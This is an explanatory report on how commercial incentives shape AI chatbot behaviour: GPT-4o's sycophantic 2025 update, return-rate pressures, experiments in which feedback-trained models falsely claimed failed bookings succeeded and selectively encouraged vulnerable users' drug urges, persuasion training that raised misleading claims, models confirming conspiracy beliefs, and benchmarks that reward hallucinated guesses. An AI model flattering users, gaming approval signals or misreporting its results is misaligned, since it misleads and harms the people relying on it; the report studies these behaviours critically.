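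### OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported, including one in which ChatGPT praised someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

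The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

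Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy with which to check their concerns, even though sycophancy was against its published rules for model behaviour. The company released the update because the test users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

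By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions overnight. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI made more specific promises in its longer account, published on 2 May. It would treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Nearly three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published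 no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### What employees told the New York Times

OpenAI's account of the decision does not mention the return rate, the share of people who come back to ChatGPT each day or week. That rate is central to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, said this was controversial at the time because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used a research demonstration. By April 2025, the return rate had become an important measure.

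Engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them to the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. One version, known as HH, stood out in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Times account also differs from OpenAI's on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, part of the company had already identified the problem that the tests missed. Some of the Times's sources are anonymous. The article also gives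 no figures for the return rate, so readers cannot tell how much extra use HH brought in.

HH failed quickly because its flattery was easy to see. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential, and vocal users began complaining right away. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to the Times that included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Public complaints therefore led OpenAI to remove the most obviously sycophantic version, but a less obvious one stayed in use for months.

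The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits. It did not tie them all to one version of the model, and a count of cases cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

OpenAI had already trained a model on users' preferences before HH. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on signals distilled from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement in internal tests of science and reasoning, but people involved in the training credited these signals with much of the model's popularity.

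GPT-4o could have become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, written just after the rollback, treats the episode as a training and evaluation error. He suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to flatter because flattery easily earned high scores from that model. He rejects the view, common among people he knows in AI, that OpenAI made the change on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. Staff who train model behaviour at the leading labs have told him about their priorities, and he reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

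Lambert may be right about the people who train the models, but the later Times reporting is about the people who choose which models to release. An engineer can add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training to make answers more helpful, without thinking about retention. If the resulting model raises the rate at which users return, and the company uses that rate to help decide what to release, the commercial incentive has still shaped the model.

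### GPT-5 and "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In an offline test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and a slower version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

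These figures show that a vendor can greatly reduce sycophancy once it decides to measure it. They would be more convincing from an outside tester, because OpenAI designed the measure, trained on a similar score and graded the result. User approval also still influenced the new product. An automatic router chose which GPT-5 model answered each question, and OpenAI continually trained it on signals including users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and measured correctness.

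OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a further improvement in October, when an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts cut by 65–80% the responses that fell short of the company's standard for people in distress. Outside experts the Times consulted agreed that GPT-5 was safer than the model it replaced, although one noted that it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

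Some users complained to OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In a comparison by the data company Surge AI, evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with the rest tied. The margin was narrow, and evaluators marked both models down for sounding like a self-help pamphlet. But vendors make release decisions on differences of a few percentage points, and this difference favoured GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model.

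In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with goals for the rest of 2025, including a 5% increase in daily active users. By the middle of October, Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Customers could then choose a personality for it, such as "candid" or "friendly".

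A 5% increase in daily users might come from faster answers, new features or advertising, and the reporting does not show that OpenAI made its models more sycophantic to achieve it. In a separate "code red" memo that December, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated by Newsday, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and put other products on hold. Personalisation could make answers more useful or more flattering. The Code Orange message does show that a senior manager regarded the safer model as a commercial problem within three months of its release.

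### Why people come back to a model that agrees with them

Other models were sycophantic too, not just GPT-4o. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

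Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time. Reddit's readers are not a perfect standard of right and wrong, but the result held when the researchers used other judges.

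Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In preregistered studies, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The endorsing model in that experiment was about as sycophantic as leading commercial products.

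After talking to the endorsing model about their own conflicts, participants rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right than those who talked to the critical model, and 10% lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality across the three experiments. They also trusted the endorsing model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

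One experiment compared warm, human-sounding replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found no significant difference in their effect on people's judgement. In another, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly, but it influenced them no more than it did those who were told it came from an AI. So a vendor that responds to complaints about sycophancy by making its model sound less gushing may make the sycophancy harder to notice without reducing its effect.

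Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers lack an incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages adoption and engagement. Their results partly support this. The 13% increase in willingness to return is a difference in ratings on a seven-point scale, about 0.6 of a point in the live conversations, and does not mean that 13% more people would return. Participants also said what they expected to do after a single session, with no subscription to renew and no rival product to try. The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval because replies meant to be neutral often came across as endorsement. The difference might have been smaller with a tactful model that told participants the truth.

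Even if the 13% led to extra visits, their value would depend on the vendor's revenue model, and few advertisers may want their ads shown beside a conversation about a family argument. HH's higher return rate is more direct evidence of a commercial reward because it measures what people did. But OpenAI withdrew HH within days, so nobody knows whether the extra visits would have lasted or whether anyone would have paid for them.

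### Training a model to win approval

Two experiments with small open models show what can happen when developers train directly on approval. The earlier one is now mainly of historical interest, but it anticipated much of what happened at OpenAI. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, already trained to be safe, and let it talk to simulated users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They then retrained it on those ratings and repeated the process.

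One set of users asked the model to book tickets. The booking tool always failed, but the users could not see that, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This is a version of the lemons problem in which the booking is a credence good, meaning users cannot judge its quality even after receiving it, so the training rewarded the model for appearing to succeed.

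Another set of users talked to the model as if to a therapist about urges such as returning to drugs. Only some would reward the model for encouraging those urges. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because a model generally has no information about the rater, whereas it may have a lot about a user, particularly if it retains earlier conversations.

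The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding conventional safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice but did improve the model's scores on public safety tests. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training.

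Williams and colleagues wrote the rules their simulated users followed when giving feedback, so the experiment shows how exploitable ratings affect a model in training, but not how often real people give such ratings. The behaviour also appeared in a Google model with 27 billion parameters, but that model is still far smaller than a commercial assistant, and commercial training uses many signals besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

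In the second experiment, the approval came from an audience that a business wanted to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in a second method, also trained them to predict the audience's reasons. The models were told to stay truthful throughout.

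The table gives results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as containing false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
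| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

One sales pitch advertised silicone, a material the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from the reported 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across all their measures, they found increases in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more of the audience while spreading less false information, so competing for approval does not always make a model less honest.

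The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. In most cases, only a small share of messages was flagged, so a large relative increase can mean a few extra messages in a thousand.

The gains carried over to people. In 56% of 925 comparisons between pitches by a trained and an untrained Llama model, human participants said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. But they judged only the pitches and had no product to compare with the description.

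### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Experiments with simulated users do not settle whether real users' ratings favour harmful answers. Anthropic can check this on its own product. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two researchers from Anthropic and two from outside it used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could lead a person to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or act in ways that did not reflect their own values.

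Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' belief that they were the target of an organised conspiracy. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This pattern held across subject areas, so it was not just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously.

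The ratings were different when a conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred. People who acted on Claude's advice, such as by sending a message it had drafted, and then showed signs of regret gave far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave more than average, because they had noticed nothing wrong. If a vendor waited a week before asking for a rating, it would receive complaints from more people who regretted a message, but it might never receive them from people who still held their false beliefs.

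This is the best evidence so far that real users reward some answers that may be bad for them, but it has limits. People chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so nobody can say how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The classifiers also make mistakes. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users, or in which users left ratings.

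They also tested whether such preferences had passed into training. Vendors often train a preference model, an AI that predicts which responses people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward signal. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to select the highest-scoring answer to each. Disempowering answers were about as common among those selected as among all the answers. Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not reproduce the bias in users' ratings. But it did not make disempowering answers less common either, so Claude's tendency to give them would survive this part of its training.

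### What a return rate can measure

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI defends its attention to return rates by arguing that people coming back shows the product is useful. It says it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It had also changed how it used feedback after the April update and begun suggesting breaks during long sessions.

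The defence is sound where users can easily judge the results, as programmers can when they run generated code. A return rate may then be a better guide than a panel of experts, because it reflects thousands of people's experience with real tasks. The defence is weaker for personal advice. Someone who asks whether her boyfriend is a narcissist may return because the answer was right or because it was comforting, and the vendor's figures look the same in either case. A higher return rate helped HH pass its review.

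Heavy use can also accompany harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that the product harmed them, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Still, a vendor cannot assume that it serves its heaviest users best.

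An average also hides harm to small groups. OpenAI estimated after the GPT-5 release that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people. If a new version made things worse for all 70 and slightly pleased everyone else, it would win the test. Its return rate might even rise, because some of those 70 would come back every day.

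Vendors can fill part of this gap by testing for sycophancy directly. Anthropic had such a test in 2022, and OpenAI has used one since the GPT-4o episode. A direct test does not depend on users noticing a problem, and when OpenAI used its test score as a reward signal, the model improved. But a test that averages over many prompts can miss behaviour aimed at a few people, as Williams and colleagues found. It also protects users only if a bad result can stop a release that would raise usage. In May 2025, OpenAI promised that behavioural problems could block a release, but the Code Orange target five months later made that promise harder to keep.

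These measurements are also becoming outdated. Two of the studies appeared in 2026, but one tested models of GPT-4o's generation, and about 60% of the conversations in the other used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. OpenAI's sycophancy scores for GPT-5 date from August 2025. Models released in 2026 were trained differently and could be better or worse, so these numbers don't measure them. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, which would let other vendors run the same analysis on their own conversations.

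## How products signal confidence and vendors describe reliability

The bookkeeper has no figure for the assistant's error rate, so she infers one from how hedged, long and neatly laid out its answers are. She also goes by any warning under them and anything a salesperson has told her firm about the product's reliability. The vendor can change any of these signals without changing how often the assistant is wrong.

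Layout alone can hide how uncertain an AI's output is. Kasneci and Kasneci call turning weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows its weakness "uncertainty laundering". For example, an assistant may have little basis for deciding whether a credit note applies, but still produce a payment summary with a single total.

Ordinary answers can mislead in a similar way. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate. But some models presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A reader in Scotland could therefore get the English rule with no sign that she should check it.

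### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some of these errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying an equal mix of true and false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20%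 of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. According to the paper, it often doesn't because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. To maximize its score, the model should therefore always guess.

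Kalai and colleagues propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold printed in the question. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points if the model is 80% sure, and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 if it is 70% sure, in which case it should decline.

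The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct total is worth $50 to the bookkeeper and a wrong one costs her $400, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 8 times the credit for a correct one, and the threshold should be about 89%. Someone who wants ideas for a newsletter title would rather have a guess than no answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds if the instructions state them.

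A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The table shows how those results score per 100 questions under different penalties.

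| Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, although it makes nearly three times as many errors as the newer one. With any of the penalties in the table, the newer model scores far higher than the older one, but still lower than it would by answering nothing. Neither model was told about these penalties, and both might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

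Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests will not help while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how much of a commercial product's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and an explanation that blames the whole field's tests is convenient for a vendor. But vendors choose which scores to advertise and can penalise wrong answers in their own training. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) blames vendors more directly, saying they could do more to limit hallucinations but are prioritising speed and scale.

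### How often current models decline and err

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests models' knowledge of fields such as law, health and software engineering, and penalises wrong answers. The net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

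Scores have risen a great deal since then. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67 on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. The rise is more impressive because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. They decline or give a partial answer on almost all the questions they don't get right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, according to a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026).

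A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. This fits a point in OpenAI's post that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model that has no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has a little must estimate whether its answer is right.

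A model can also raise its accuracy by answering more often. In a test by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of the questions, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it also answered more of the questions it could not get right, so wrong answers rose from about 22.0% of all questions to 23.8%. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, stayed level, though accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

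In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the scoring of its Decision Index, a ranking of specialised decision models. A right answer now scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's stated confidence. The index also lets models decline questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining.

### Would users leave a product that often declines?

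Wei Xing argues in ScienceAlert that the proposed scoring would ruin the user experience. He says people used to confident answers would probably abandon ChatGPT if it responded "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, which he calls a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis. But the paper's 20% figure is a hypothetical share of birthdays that appear once in training, and few people ask chatbots for computer scientists' birthdays. A product that can search the web should also need to decline less often, although Kalai and colleagues note that the incentive to guess remains whenever a search fails.

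A vendor could test Xing's prediction by giving some users a version that declines more often and comparing return rates. No vendor appears to have published such a test. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

The evidence supports Xing in that people do not reliably choose accuracy. When the British consumer group Which? tested AI tools on consumer questions, ChatGPT was the most used among the people it surveyed but scored 64%, second to bottom. The less familiar Perplexity came top with 71%. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a product-search experiment in which people choosing a car found AI search more satisfying than traditional search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

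However, errors that people notice may also reduce their trust in the vendor. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, 21% of people who use AI to find facts and often met hallucinations rated chatbots' trustworthiness at six or more out of ten, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never met them. Distrustful people may look harder for mistakes, though. The one in nine daily users who had "never" met a hallucination may have missed some, in which case those errors would not have reduced their trust.

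Google's decision to sell models with a 4% hallucination rate also suggests that a vendor can let a model decline to answer and still have a viable product. The evidence is inconclusive, because a benchmark of difficult facts is a poor measure of how often ordinary users of the Gemini app see a refusal.

Instead of declining hard tasks, an assistant could answer them and mark the answers for checking. This is also honest, and it may be more profitable. In the earlier case, the bookkeeper's assistant has an error rate of 1% on nine tasks in ten and 41% on the rest, which are the hard tasks. The table uses the same made-up costs as before.

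| What the assistant does | Tasks delegated | User's net benefit | Vendor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds equally sure of everything; user knows the 5% rate and checks all | 86 | $3,698 | $43 |
| Sounds equally sure of everything; user believes 2% and checks nothing | 92 | $3,128 | $46 |
| Declines the hard tasks | 86 | $4,147 | $43 |
| Marks the hard tasks; user checks only those | 92 | $4,311 | $46 |

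The vendor earns as much by marking the hard tasks as by misleading the user, and marking them leaves her $1,183 better off. She delegates nearly all the easy tasks without checking, and still delegates about six of the ten hard ones and checks the results. Xing's objection applies more to the third row than to the fourth. But the fourth row holds only if the assistant can identify the hard tasks and the user responds to its marks.

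### What wording and length do to trust

A model may contain better information about its own uncertainty than its wording conveys. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a way to compare the two. Researchers ask a model the same question many times and count how many answers contradict the original. If 30% do, its internal confidence is 70%. A second model then estimates how likely to be true the original answer would seem to a reader who judged only by its wording. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means wording tracks confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

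Hedging that matched a model's internal confidence would direct users towards the answers that most need checking. Even a perfect match would not guarantee accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants read models' answers to multiple-choice and short factual questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence.

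Longer explanations also made participants more confident, even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. A vendor whose users equate length with care has a reason to supply long answers, and if it charges per token, it also earns more from them. The experiments used models that are now outdated, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the finding about length concerns readers, who have changed less than the models have.

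Explanations and citations can mislead in the same way. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations in one experiment made people rate answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on incorrect answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer.

Hedging can reduce overreliance. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so whether a hedge works may depend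 on small differences in phrasing.

Too much hedging makes people reject correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises evidence that hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. If an assistant hedges on every total, the bookkeeper can't tell from the hedges which totals to check. She may check them all or learn to ignore the hedges. She earlier lost about $345 by believing that a 2% error rate was 10%, and a vendor that tells its model to sound unsure of everything could cause the same loss.

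Well-placed doubt may not help either if the user cannot resolve it. The same paper describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people saw the AI's confidence score for each case. They accepted more of its high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The bookkeeper can check an answer against the invoices, but someone asking about a rash may have nothing to compare it with.

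### Do disclaimers change what people do?

A standard warning is the simplest way to signal doubt, but vendors' models have largely stopped giving one in medical answers. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sonali Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. It searched the outputs for statements that the model was not a doctor or that its answer did not replace professional advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers to the questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For the images, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

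The decline fits a commercial motive. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to MIT Technology Review that companies might be dropping disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. OpenAI would not tell the magazine whether it had reduced them on purpose. Alternatively, training that rewarded direct answers may have removed the disclaimers without anyone deciding to. The models had also become more accurate, which made a warning on every answer less necessary. The researchers examined only the answers, so they would not have counted a permanent notice elsewhere on the screen.

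How much safety users lost when products dropped their disclaimers depends on whether they had been paying attention to them. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. In one experiment, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how much of ChatGPT's advice medical students took when making diagnoses. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular false statements they read.

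A general warning gives the bookkeeper no reason to check one total rather than another. In one of the reviewed studies, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail found more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three different kinds of task. A notice that the assistant often misreads credit notes, if it does, would therefore be more useful to the bookkeeper. Vendors have the data to write such notices, but rivals can quote a specific weakness in a sales pitch, unlike a general warning that the assistant "can make mistakes".

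Blanchard and colleagues also note that most of the experiments measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they became suspicious or tried to check it. A warning that prompted people to check but left them unable to find the error would look the same as one they ignored.

### Sales claims and the evidence for them

Some legal research vendors have promised more than their products delivered. After lawyers got into trouble for citing invented cases, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters told customers that its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted legal content. A Stanford-led team tested these products in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025, *Hallucination-Free?*). The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did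 not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about 33%. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

The legal products were better than GPT-4, so their vendors had a real improvement to sell. The LexisNexis promise could also be true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real cases, even if those cases do not support the answer. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" may well conclude that she can skip the check she most needs to make, which is reading the case.

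These results are now dated. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three newer legal research products with practising lawyers. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Lexis and Westlaw did not take part, so the test does not show how much their products had improved. Buyers can also now consult stricter tests. The legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the AI company Harvey gives no credit to a piece of work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

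Authorities have acted on reliability claims in at least two cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Under a September 2024 settlement, Pieces must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or have an independent auditor support it. It must also tell customers about known or potentially harmful uses of its products. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

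No hospital could realistically have checked the figure itself. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the bookkeeper, it would have had to review about 300,000 summaries thoroughly and find no severe errors to be 95% confident in the claim. The result would also depend on what Pieces counted as severe. Such a precise number sounds like a measurement, so it is more persuasive than "highly accurate", but it is no easier for a buyer to test.

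In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado over its claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the Commission, the developers had trained the underlying model only on academic writing, and independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers, but imposes no fine.

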